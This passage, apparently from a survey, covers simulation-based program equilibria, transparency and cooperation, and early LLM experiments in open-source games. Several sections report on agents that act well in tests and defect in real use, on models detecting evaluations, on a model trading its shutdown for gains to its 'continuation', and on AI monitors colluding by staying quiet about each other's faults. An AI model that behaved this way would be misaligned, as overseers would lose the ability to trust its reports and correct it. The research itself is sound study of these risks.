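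Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this by having the program occasionally cooperate without looking at the opponent:

```
ε-GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run opponent(ε-GroundedFairBot) and play the same move
```

When two of these programs meet, each run has a chance ε of cooperating without starting another run. Eventually one does, and every earlier run in the chain copies its move, so both programs cooperate. This works even if the programs have different source code or different values of ε.

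Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. For the program, the rounds exist only inside the simulations. The same construction turns any repeated-game strategy that reacts only to the opponent's last move into a program for the one-shot game.

### How large ε can be

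If ε is too large, the opponent can defect now and then and get away with it. Suppose that the opponent cooperates with probability $q$. Then ε-GroundedFairBot cooperates with probability

$$p = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,q.$$

The two moves are independent, because the opponent's real run and its simulated run use different random numbers. With the standard payoffs, the opponent earns on average

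$$U(q) = 3qp + 5(1-q)p + (1-q)(1-p) = 1 + 4\varepsilon + (3-5\varepsilon)\,q - (1-\varepsilon)\,q^2.$$

Always cooperating gives $U(1) = 3$. The curve bends downwards, so $q = 1$ is the best reply exactly when the curve is not already falling there:

$$U'(1) = (3 - 5\varepsilon) - 2(1-\varepsilon) = 1 - 3\varepsilon \ge 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \varepsilon \le \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

One can also see this without calculus. An opponent that starts to defect with a small probability $\delta$ gains 2 each time it defects, because it gets 5 instead of 3. But ε-GroundedFairBot's probability of defecting then rises by $(1-\varepsilon)\delta$, and each of those extra defections lowers the opponent's payoff by 3. The opponent doesn't benefit from deviating as long as $3(1-\varepsilon) \ge 2$.

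When ε is 1/2, the best reply is to cooperate half the time, which earns 3.125. The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* sets the payoff for defecting alone at 4 instead of 5, and the limit there is 2/3.

ε also shouldn't be too small, because a smaller ε means more runs on average. Each run ends the chain with probability ε, so the expected number of runs, counting the first, is $1/\varepsilon$, or 3 when ε is 1/3 and 100 when it is 0.01. But ε-GroundedFairBot is slightly exploitable, since it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. It earns $1-\varepsilon$ in that match, so a smaller ε reduces the loss.

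In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Filan objected that long chains of simulations are wasteful, since the programs just call each other back and forth until one of them stops. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could detect the pattern, draw the length of the chain at random and skip the simulations.

### Meeting other programs

ε-GroundedFairBot also cooperates with DupocBot. Its code guarantees that it cooperates whenever DupocBot does, and DupocBot cooperates if it can prove that ε-GroundedFairBot will. By Löb's theorem that proof exists, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows for the version without a proof budget. PrudentBot needs a small change, because it cooperates only with programs that provably defect against DefectBot, and ε-GroundedFairBot sometimes doesn't. The two cooperate if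 PrudentBot accepts a probability of defection of $1-\varepsilon$ as good enough. CliqueBot defects against all of them.

Like DupocBot, ε-GroundedFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and passes up the payoff of 5. Oesterheld told Filan that he isn't sure how bad this is. A strategic player might choose at random between CooperateBot, a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, a third that checks how programs behave towards the second, and so on. A program that defects against CooperateBot would then lose the second program's cooperation whenever it faced that one instead.

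A program also can't easily use simulation to find out whether its opponent would tolerate defection. Running the opponent against a simple stand-in such as CooperateBot shows only how it treats the stand-in. A forum post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, points out that a code-reading opponent can recognise any such test, behave well in it and defect in the real game.

The post also describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for at most one second and defects if it has no answer by then. BudgetBot can cooperate, but it defects against an ε-GroundedFairBot whose chain of simulations runs too long. Real software nearly always has some time limit, which is a practical reason to keep ε well above zero.

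### Three or more players

With three players, the obvious extension is for each program to simulate both of the others. Each run then starts $2(1-\varepsilon)$ new runs on average. If ε is below 1/2, this number is greater than 1, so the average number of runs grows with each generation. When ε is 0.1, each run starts 1.8 others on average, and the tenth generation averages about 357 runs.

Many of these simulations never end. Let $h$ be the probability that a run finishes. A run finishes if it cooperates at once, which happens with probability $\varepsilon$, or if both of the runs it starts finish, so $h = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)h^2$. The solutions are 1 and $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that $h$ cannot exceed $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2. When $\varepsilon$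 is 0.1, at least 89 percent of runs go on forever. An $\varepsilon$ above 1/2 would prevent this, but the programs would then ignore the other players more than half the time.

Simulating one randomly chosen player is sometimes enough. It works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma because a program can punish everyone at once by defecting, so it doesn't need to know who started it. Cooper and colleagues give a game where it fails. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can only punish, by taking 3 from player 2 or player 3 and giving it to the other. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and finds a defection, player 2 may have started it or may be punishing player 3 for a defection further down the chain of simulations. If player 1 guesses wrong, it rewards the player who started it.

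Their solution is to control the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Each program gets a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input and finds the first number below ε. The number of entries before that one is the program's "time step". At time step 0, the program plays an opening move without simulating anyone. At any later time step, it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same list with entries removed from the front.

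Suppose ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The program is at time step 2. It runs every player's program on the part of the list starting at 0.04, which is time step 0, and then on the part starting at 0.35, which is time step 1. This gives it two rounds of simulated history, to which it can apply any repeated-game strategy, such as punishing whichever player defected first. The simulated programs are always at earlier time steps, so everything halts. The number of calls still grows very quickly, but most of them are duplicates. If the programs store and reuse results, the expected running time is finite and grows only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, provided the strategy is quick to compute.

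In the game with the punisher, a player who defects with probability $q$ gains $5q$ in expectation, but loses 3 to player 1's punishment and 3 to the other player's retaliation, each with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)q$. Defecting therefore lowers the player's expected payoff if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/6.

### Which outcomes simulation can reach

The standard of comparison is Tennenholtz's theorem that programs that compare texts can sustain every reachable outcome that gives each player at least a certain minimum, and no others. That minimum is the player's minimax value, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible:

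$$v_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, s_{-i}).$$

Here $s_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone except player $i$. In this theorem, players may randomise, but only independently of one another. Economists call results of this form folk theorems, after similar ones for repeated games.

The original ε-GroundedFairBot and similar programs fall well short of this, even with two players, because they react to only one past move. Cooper and colleagues' programs do much better, but how much better depends on whether all the players' programs receive the same list of random numbers.

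If they do, the real programs are all at the same time step and simulate the same history. The one-shot game is then equivalent to a repeated game that stops at a random round, and a folk theorem holds. Any payoffs the players can produce, including by coordinating on a shared coin flip, are possible in equilibrium if each player gets strictly more than its minimax value.

Without a shared list, each program simulates a different history, so punishment can fail. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. The first pirate gets 14 by defecting, unless both of the others have hired a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. The punishment therefore works only if the other two apply it together.

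Now suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, and bases the decision on a random number that stays the same throughout any one program's simulations. Each of the other two programs detects the defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other and of what the first pirate really does. Both hire a lawyer with probability 9/16. In the remaining cases the first pirate gets 14 or 10, which averages 13. The expected payoff is

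$$\tfrac{9}{16}\times 9 + \tfrac{7}{16}\times 13 = 10.75,$$

which is more than the 10 from cooperating. If the other two punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still gets about 10.66. Text comparison doesn't have this weakness, because it detects the changed program itself, however rarely that program misbehaves.

Cooper and colleagues prove that the pirates' problem affects every program that uses the others' code only by running it, as long as programs can't punish by refusing to halt. Simulation without shared randomness therefore can't achieve every equilibrium in Tennenholtz's theorem. A folk theorem still holds when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the game with the punisher. It is not yet known exactly which equilibria are possible in general.

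Dropping the requirement that everyone simulate brings some gains. In one of their two-player games, the first player can keep \$3 or send it to the second, who receives \$6 and can either keep it all or return \$4. The second player submits a program that always returns the \$4. The first player's program simulates it twice and sends the \$3 only if it returns the \$4 both times. Two simulations are necessary because, with one, the second player could keep everything a quarter of the time and earn \$2.25 on average instead of \$2. With two, the second player can't average more than \$2, however often it keeps everything.

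Shared randomness is harder to arrange than to assume, because the players have to agree on which of many public sources of random numbers to use and how to use it. Oesterheld told Filan that the programs still halt if players choose slightly different values of ε, but they no longer match a repeated game exactly.

### When simulation has a cost

The results so far assume that both players can simulate each other for free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games where only one player can simulate the other and has to pay to do it. In its main example, Alice is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her savings of \$100,000. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble each make \$25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes Alice's savings and the profit, \$150,000 in all. Without simulation, Bobble is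 too likely to defect, so Alice declines and neither makes any money.

Now suppose Bobble shares enough of the code for Alice to test the assistant in a sandbox for \$7,000. This creates a new equilibrium in which Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly, while Bobble defects with probability 7%. Each probability makes the other side indifferent between its two options. If Alice trusts blindly, she has a 7% chance of losing \$100,000, an expected loss equal to the \$7,000 cost of simulating. Bobble gets \$25,000 by cooperating and the same on average by defecting, which yields \$150,000 with probability 1/6. On average, Alice ends up \$16,250 better off than if she had walked away, and Bobble \$25,000 better off.

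Alice doesn't simulate more often when simulation is cheaper. At a cost of \$1,000, Bobble would defect only 1 percent of the time, but Alice would still simulate with probability 5/6, because that probability keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The old outcome, in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away, also remains an equilibrium.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players if simulating takes few enough resources, the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player, and the simulator's choice between equally good replies doesn't affect the other player. In other games, simulation can leave both players worse off. Suppose two partners could start a profitable business, and one of them would protect the proceeds with a password. If the other could learn the password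 by simulating that partner, the money wouldn't be safe, so the business would never start. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can help the simulator but never hurt them.

### Copying, proof and simulation compared

| | Copying | Proof | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small code changes** | End cooperation | Harmless if a proof still fits the budget | Harmless if behaviour stays the same |
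| **Computing cost** | One text comparison | Impractical by exhaustive search | About 1/ε runs with two players |
| **Three or more players** | Full folk theorem | Group cooperation, but no full folk theorem yet | Folk theorem with shared randomness, less without |

Cooperating only with exact copies takes little compute and gives the strongest theorem, but the players have to agree on a text in advance. Looser text checks are risky. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament, from around 2014, in which many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

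Duclaux and colleagues note that a successful simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does. But unlike a program that searches for proofs, a simulator doesn't need to understand the program it runs, so simulation is probably the better method for large neural networks. Overseers therefore can't count on the opacity of neural networks to prevent collusion between agents that can run each other. Filan suggested combining the two methods in a program that looks for a proof first and simulates if it finds none.

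Simulation depends on the opponent behaving the same way in the simulation as in reality. ε-GroundedFairBot meets this condition because the simulated opponent receives the same input as the real one. An AI agent acting in the world receives far more input than one source file, and a simulation has to reproduce all of it convincingly. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder as situations grow more complicated and agents more capable.

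## Measuring how much agents must know about each other to cooperate

The programs in the last two sections receive their opponent's complete source code, but real agents usually know much less about each other. A company may let outsiders query its model without releasing the weights, or two agents may know only that they run on the same base model. To study such cases, researchers quantify and vary transparency, meaning how much an agent can learn about another agent's program before acting.

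Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, did this with a single probability. They wanted to explain why people cooperate in one-shot games more often than standard theory predicts. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost $c$ to give the other player a benefit $b$. Suppose a player expects the other to cooperate with probability $\beta$, but also believes that the other would notice a decision to defect with probability $r$, and would then defect too. Cooperating earns $\beta b - c$ on average and defecting earns $(1-r)\beta b$, so cooperating is better if

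$$r\beta b > c.$$

If $b$ is 3, $c$ is 1 and the player otherwise expects cooperation, $r$ must be more than one third. People might get the clue from a guilty face, but programs have to get it from some measurement of the code or its behaviour.

### Cooperating with similar programs

One candidate measure is a score for how similar two programs are. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, study games in which each program receives only a number measuring how different it is from its opponent. In their simplest example, a program is a threshold $\theta$ and cooperates if the measured difference is at most $\theta$. The measured difference is $|\theta_1 - \theta_2|$ plus noise drawn independently for each player, uniformly between 0 and 1. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4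 and the cooperator gets 0.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, the measured difference never exceeds it, so both always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold to $1-\delta$. The programs now differ by $\delta$, so player 1 defects with probability $2\delta$. Player 2's program is unchanged, but it now defects with probability $\delta$. In this game, a defection always raises the defector's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 3. Player 1 therefore gains $2\delta$ from its own defections and loses $3\delta$ from player 2's, so it does better by keeping its threshold at 1.

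Whether full cooperation is stable depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs from the earlier sections (5, 3, 1 and 0), defecting against a cooperator gains 2, so player 1 would gain about $4\delta$ and still lose only $3\delta$, which makes full cooperation unstable. The most cooperative equilibrium then has thresholds of 2/3, and each program cooperates two thirds of the time.

The main theorem is much more general. For any outcome that gives each player at least its minimax value, there is some measure of difference that makes the outcome an equilibrium. Tennenholtz's programs can sustain the same outcomes with full access to each other's code, whereas here the measure only needs two values. The proof defines the difference as 0 if both players submit their intended programs and 1 otherwise. Each program plays its part in the outcome at 0 and punishes the other player at 1. CliqueBot works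 the same way, except that it compares the programs itself. The theorem shows what a purpose-built measure could achieve, but not that an ordinary measure of similarity would achieve the same.

A further theorem covers more natural similarity measures in symmetric games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two actions. The measure must treat the players alike, rate copies as the most similar, and let a player look as different as possible whatever strategy it plays. If such a game has a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, both players earn the same in it, because a player who earned less could submit a copy of the other's program instead. Similarity scores may therefore avoid some of the unequal outcomes that full transparency allows.

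Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also tested whether neural networks can learn to cooperate this way. They built a harder Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means computing a complicated function. Full cooperation gives each player −1, and full defection gives each −5. Two networks took turns adjusting to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended up defecting against each other, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperation is hard to learn here because a network benefits from cooperating with similar networks only if its opponent already does the same.

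They then pretrained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and a randomly generated opponent. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining but unlearned part of this when they trained against each other. In the end, 26 of 28 runs settled into partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. Cooperative equilibria therefore existed, but ordinary training almost never found them. This is mildly reassuring about accidental collusion, though only for small networks trained from scratch.

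### Acting on a belief about the opponent

Duclaux and colleagues replace the score with a belief, which lists the programs that a program might be facing and gives a probability for each. If the opponent submits $\pi$, the program receives the belief $\tau(\pi)$, where $\tau$ is a rule called the transparency map. With full transparency, $\tau(\pi)$ gives $\pi$ a probability of 1. With no transparency, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits.

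To act on a belief, the belief-reading version of DupocBot takes each candidate in turn and searches for a proof that the candidate would cooperate with it. It adds up the probabilities of the candidates that pass and cooperates if the total is at least $\alpha$, which Duclaux and colleagues call its caution. Suppose the belief is 50 percent DupocBot, 30 percent CooperateBot and 20 percent DefectBot. The first two pass, so the total is 0.8, and the program cooperates at a caution of 0.8 but defects at 0.9. If the opponent is in fact DefectBot, the program with a caution of 0.8 gets the worst payoff. DupocBot is unexploitable when it reads the opponent's code, but it loses this guarantee when it acts on a belief.

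### Changes that the other player cannot detect

Partial information about a program is worthless for sustaining cooperation if it has nothing to do with how the program will behave. Duclaux and colleagues make this precise. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program $\pi$ it might submit, any belief $\mu$ its program might receive and any action $x$, there is another program $\rho$ that

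- gives the opponent the same belief as $\pi$, and
- plays $x$ when it receives $\mu$.

If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are exactly the Nash equilibria without randomisation of the base game.

1. Take a program equilibrium in which the players submit $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, which play $a_1$ and $a_2$. Let $\mu$ be the belief that player 1's program receives.
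2. Let $x$ be the best action for player 1 against $a_2$. By assumption, player 1 has a program $\rho$ that looks like $\pi_1$ to the opponent and plays $x$ on $\mu$.
3. Suppose player 1 submits $\rho$ instead. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays $a_2$.
4. Player 2's program hasn't changed, so $\rho$ receives $\mu$ and plays $x$. Player 1 now earns $u_1(x, a_2)$, the most it can get against $a_2$.
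5. In an equilibrium, no switch is profitable. So $a_1$ must already earn that much, which makes it a best reply to $a_2$.
6. The same argument applies to player 2, so $(a_1, a_2)$ is a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, the players can reproduce any such equilibrium by submitting programs that ignore their input.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. Steps 1 to 5 use only player 1's ability to change undetectably, so one player with this ability is enough to rule out mutual cooperation.

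Suppose a buyer runs black-box tests on a seller's agent, using a thousand sample negotiations, before dealing with it. The seller can submit an agent that behaves perfectly in all thousand and cheats in every other negotiation. The buyer would see the same results from an honest agent, so the tests give the seller no reason to be honest in the real negotiation. Testing deters cheating only if the agent can't distinguish the real negotiation from a test.

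AI models can sometimes tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, points out that the ability can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it knows it is in a test, or badly because it knows a simulation has no real consequences. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert behaviour, while adding reasoning about being in a test reduced it.

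### Eight programs with full transparency

Duclaux and colleagues ran computations on a library of eight programs to see how transparency affects cooperation. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. These are the same payoffs as in Capraro and Halpern's game with $b=3$ and $c=1$.

| Program | When it cooperates |
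|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | Always |
| **DefectBot** | Never |
| **TitForTatBot** | The opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| **DBot** | The opponent defects against DefectBot |
| **OBot** | The opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| **EBot** | The opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or MirrorBot |
| **DupocBot** | It finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it |
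| **CupodBot** | It finds no proof that the opponent defects against it |

With full transparency and large proof budgets, the row program earns:

| | Coop. | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | Dupoc | Cupod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
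| **DBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1* | 2 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **EBot** | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1* | 2 |
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3* | 0 | 3* | 2 | 3 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The starred payoffs depend on the unsolved question of whether DupocBot can prove within its budget that another search failed. The table assumes it can't.

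Players may also choose at random among the programs, so the game has infinitely many equilibria. All of them are mixtures of 21 extreme equilibria, which fall into three separate groups:

- **Full cooperation (16 extreme equilibria).** Both players use DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, and earn 2.
- **Partial cooperation (1).** Both players mix CooperateBot, OBot and EBot with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. They both cooperate with probability 11/18 and earn 1.5 on average.
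- **Full defection (4).** Both players use DefectBot, in some cases mixed with OBot, and earn 0.

DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9. This is because, as the table shows, DefectBot exploits CooperateBot and OBot exploits TitForTatBot, but nothing exploits DupocBot. In a mixture of 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot and 1/9 DupocBot, DefectBot and OBot would each earn 2, the same as the cooperators. With any less DupocBot, one of them would earn more.

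Duclaux and colleagues then used replicator dynamics to see which equilibrium a population would reach. They simulated 1,000 populations with random starting shares of each bot, and all of them ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every run, and CooperateBot and TitForTatBot both survived with it in 955. DefectBot earns more than DupocBot only against CooperateBot, so it loses its advantage once it has driven down the number of CooperateBots.

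### Reducing transparency

In the next experiment, Duclaux and colleagues varied what the programs know about their opponents. They built beliefs in two ways, both of which give more probability to programs that resemble the real opponent. The behavioural version measures resemblance by counting how many of the eight programs two candidates treat differently. For example, DupocBot and TitForTatBot differ against two of them, and DupocBot and DefectBot differ against three. The syntactic version counts the edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's. A single setting controls how strongly the belief concentrates on the programs closest to the real opponent.

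They measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes:

$$t = 1 - \frac{H(B \mid S)}{\log_2 N}.$$

$B$ is the opponent's program, drawn at random from the $N$ programs in the library, and $S$ is one candidate drawn from the belief that $B$ produces. $H(B \mid S)$ is the average uncertainty about $B$, in bits, that remains once $S$ is known. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits, so a transparency of 0.48 means that the signal removes 1.44 bits on average.

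Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria and simulated populations at 101 levels of transparency from 0 to 1. Full cooperation first becomes an equilibrium at these levels:

| Caution | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. With the behavioural signal and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no population ends there once a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

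Below the threshold, populations nearly always end in mutual defection. The exceptions are three narrow ranges with the behavioural signal, such as 0.13 to 0.15 at a caution of 0.8. There, populations cycle among four programs, and mutual cooperation occurs about a fifth of the time.

Some of this follows from the design. A program changes its move only when the probability of acceptable opponents crosses its caution level, so outcomes can only change in jumps. At a caution of 1, a program must be certain that its opponent is acceptable, which is impossible below full transparency because every belief leaves some probability for DefectBot. The design doesn't guarantee that populations will settle on cooperation as soon as it becomes stable, but in the simulations they do.

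### How robust the thresholds are

The thresholds describe what these programs need, and a cleverer program could need much less. In both versions of the signal, the belief always gives the real opponent the highest probability, so a program that acted on its best guess would always identify its opponent correctly at any transparency above zero. The eight programs can't do this because they treat the belief as real uncertainty. They also all have the same level of caution, which would be unlikely if different people had designed them.

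At least with full transparency, the choice of library had little effect on cooperation in these tests. Without CupodBot, all populations still reached full cooperation. The share that did so fell to 97.5 percent when Duclaux and colleagues added CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot, which cooperate with everyone except CupodBot and DupocBot respectively. DefectBot scores 3 against DupocTrollBot and DupocBot scores 0, so DupocTrollBot helps defectors against the main cooperator. Adding CIMCIC and its mirror image as well brought the share back to 100 percent. However, all of these libraries contain DupocBot, and none of the fully cooperative equilibria would survive without it or a similar program.

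The unresolved proofs are a bigger problem. If DupocBot can prove what it needs to about DBot and EBot, it cooperates with both, and the starred payoffs all become 2. With full transparency this changes little, since 95.9 percent of populations still reach full cooperation and the rest are still defecting at the end of the simulation. With partial transparency, the single threshold disappears. At higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps above them where full cooperation is impossible, so more transparency could destroy cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues therefore claim the threshold pattern only for the case in which the proofs don't fit. They also leave open whether more transparency helps in general, because it exposes defectors but also changes the inputs of the cooperative programs.

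The experiments cover only two-player games and don't use language models. Duclaux and colleagues expect the same effect in frontier models but haven't tested this.

### Language models that learn they are alike

The closest evidence comes from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, in which Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, from 0 to 100 percent. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 percent and reached full cooperation at a score between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent but never at 100. Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players.

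Many of the models treated the score as the probability $s$ that the other player would make the same choice. With the payoffs from earlier sections, a player who reasons this way and otherwise expects cooperation would expect 3 from cooperating and $s + 5(1-s)$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $s$ is at least 1/2. But the score is fixed before the model decides, so defecting doesn't lower it. In the threshold game, by contrast, a player who became more inclined to defect also became measurably less similar to the other player.

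The models were also poor judges of which scores to trust. When the prompt attributed the score to random coin tosses or die rolls, only the DeepSeek and Gemma models recognised it as noise, and even they cooperated 100 percent of the time in some cases. An owner could replace its agent with a defector without affecting a random score, so by the theorem on undetectable deviations, this cooperation isn't an equilibrium between the owners. Scores based on benchmark answers have a similar weakness, because an agent can give the same answers as before and still defect in the game. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated scores to manipulate deployed agents.

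Models may also cooperate with their copies for reasons largely unrelated to predicting them. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) had models divide credits and tasks between themselves and another agent. In one condition, the prompt told the models that the evaluation would run many times and that their average earnings would count. This should make cooperating with copies more attractive, since a copy will probably do the same. But GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became less cooperative. Claude Fable 5.1 started to favour its copies, as we would expect if models cooperate because they predict that their copies will too, but it had already been cooperating with nearly everyone.

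GPT-5.6 Sol's choices also depended on wording. It often accepted its own shutdown in exchange for a large gain to its "continuation", but almost never did so when the prompt called the beneficiary a "fork" and otherwise described it identically. A model of what agents know about each other can't explain that difference.

### Collusion or useful cooperation

Duclaux and colleagues warn that collusion becomes stable at the threshold when two AI monitors would both gain by keeping quiet about each other's faults. They conclude that designers of oversight schemes should pay attention to what the agents can learn about one another.

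Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues see the same mechanism as a promising way to improve dealings between agents with different owners. They imagine a mediator who tells the agents how similar they are so that they will cooperate. Crossing the threshold would benefit the two hospitals whose purchasing agents would otherwise hoard supplies.

Withholding information may not be enough to keep similar agents from cooperating. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) compared the internal representations of 23 open-weight models and had all 276 pairs, including each model with itself, play cooperative games. Pairs with more similar representations did better, even though the games gave them no similarity score. In a word-guessing game, the most similar pairs made about 66 percent more correct guesses than the least similar.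 This result is a correlation, and guessing a partner's word is very different from covering up its faults. But monitors built on the same base model would have this similarity from the start, whatever their designers told them about each other.

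## Testing open-source games with language models and trained policies

Theoretical work on open-source games uses programs short enough to analyse by hand. Language models can write new programs and read ones that nobody has analysed, so researchers have started to run these games as experiments. Earlier attempts relied on human programmers, whose programs gained little from reading their opponents' code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls an open tournament in 2013 whose top three programs ignored the opponent's code and played at random.

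Anyone designing such an experiment has to decide what a player submits and who reads it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner stayed closest to the theory by having language models write programs that receive each other's code. In Glass's game, players submit a strategy in ordinary prose, and a language model works out what it means for a given opponent. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has a model read the opponent's program and write a reply to it. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces programs with numerical parameters and lets each player's behaviour depend on both players' parameters. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) sets out a theory in which the strategy is the prompt given to a language model.

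| | A player submits | Who reads the opponent's strategy | Finished strategy responds to the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner** | A program | The model between matches, the program during them | Yes, if the program uses the code |
| **Glass** | A prose document | A language model | Yes |
| **Lin and colleagues** | A program | The model, while writing | No |
| **Todorov and colleagues** | A number | A fixed formula | Yes |

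The last column matters most, because a program that reads nothing during the game can't deter defection the way CliqueBot does.

### Predicting what a program will do

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models understand strategic code. Their benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players play repeatedly. The strategies come from a public Python library and average 76 lines. A model reads one strategy and predicts whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The prediction is then checked against the result of running the strategy.

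Names such as "TitForTat" would give the answer away, so the researchers also prepared a masked version, without comments or informative class names, and an obfuscated version, in which random strings replace nearly every name. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
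| **DeepSeek-V3, step by step** | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| **GPT-4.1, step by step** | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| **Mistral Small, step by step** | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| **Mistral Small, answer only** | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

Reasoning helped far more than names did. Models also did worse on the 85 strategies that use random numbers, though chance may explain part of this. A strategy that defects 5 percent of the time never defects in about 60 percent of ten-round matches. If the correct answer comes from a single match, even a model that understood the strategy perfectly would be right only about 60 percent of the time.

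All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have long overtaken them. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with 2026 models, but they would surely reach at least 88 percent. The AI agents that wrote most of the Lean proofs for Duclaux and colleagues had to reason about programs that search for proofs about each other, which is much harder than tracing ten rounds of play.

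A bigger limitation is that SPARC doesn't test whether a model can predict how a strategy responds to a defector. CooperateBot and tit for tat both cooperate for ten rounds with a cooperator, so the correct answer to SPARC's question is "yes" for both, but a player can safely exploit only CooperateBot. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that an agent able to recognise conditionally cooperative code could decide to reciprocate, but SPARC's question doesn't distinguish such code from code that always cooperates. A correct prediction also doesn't guarantee a sensible response. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes models that understand their opponents but fail to act on that understanding, and a prompting method that tries to fix this by making the model predict the opponent's move first.

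### Agents that rewrite their programs

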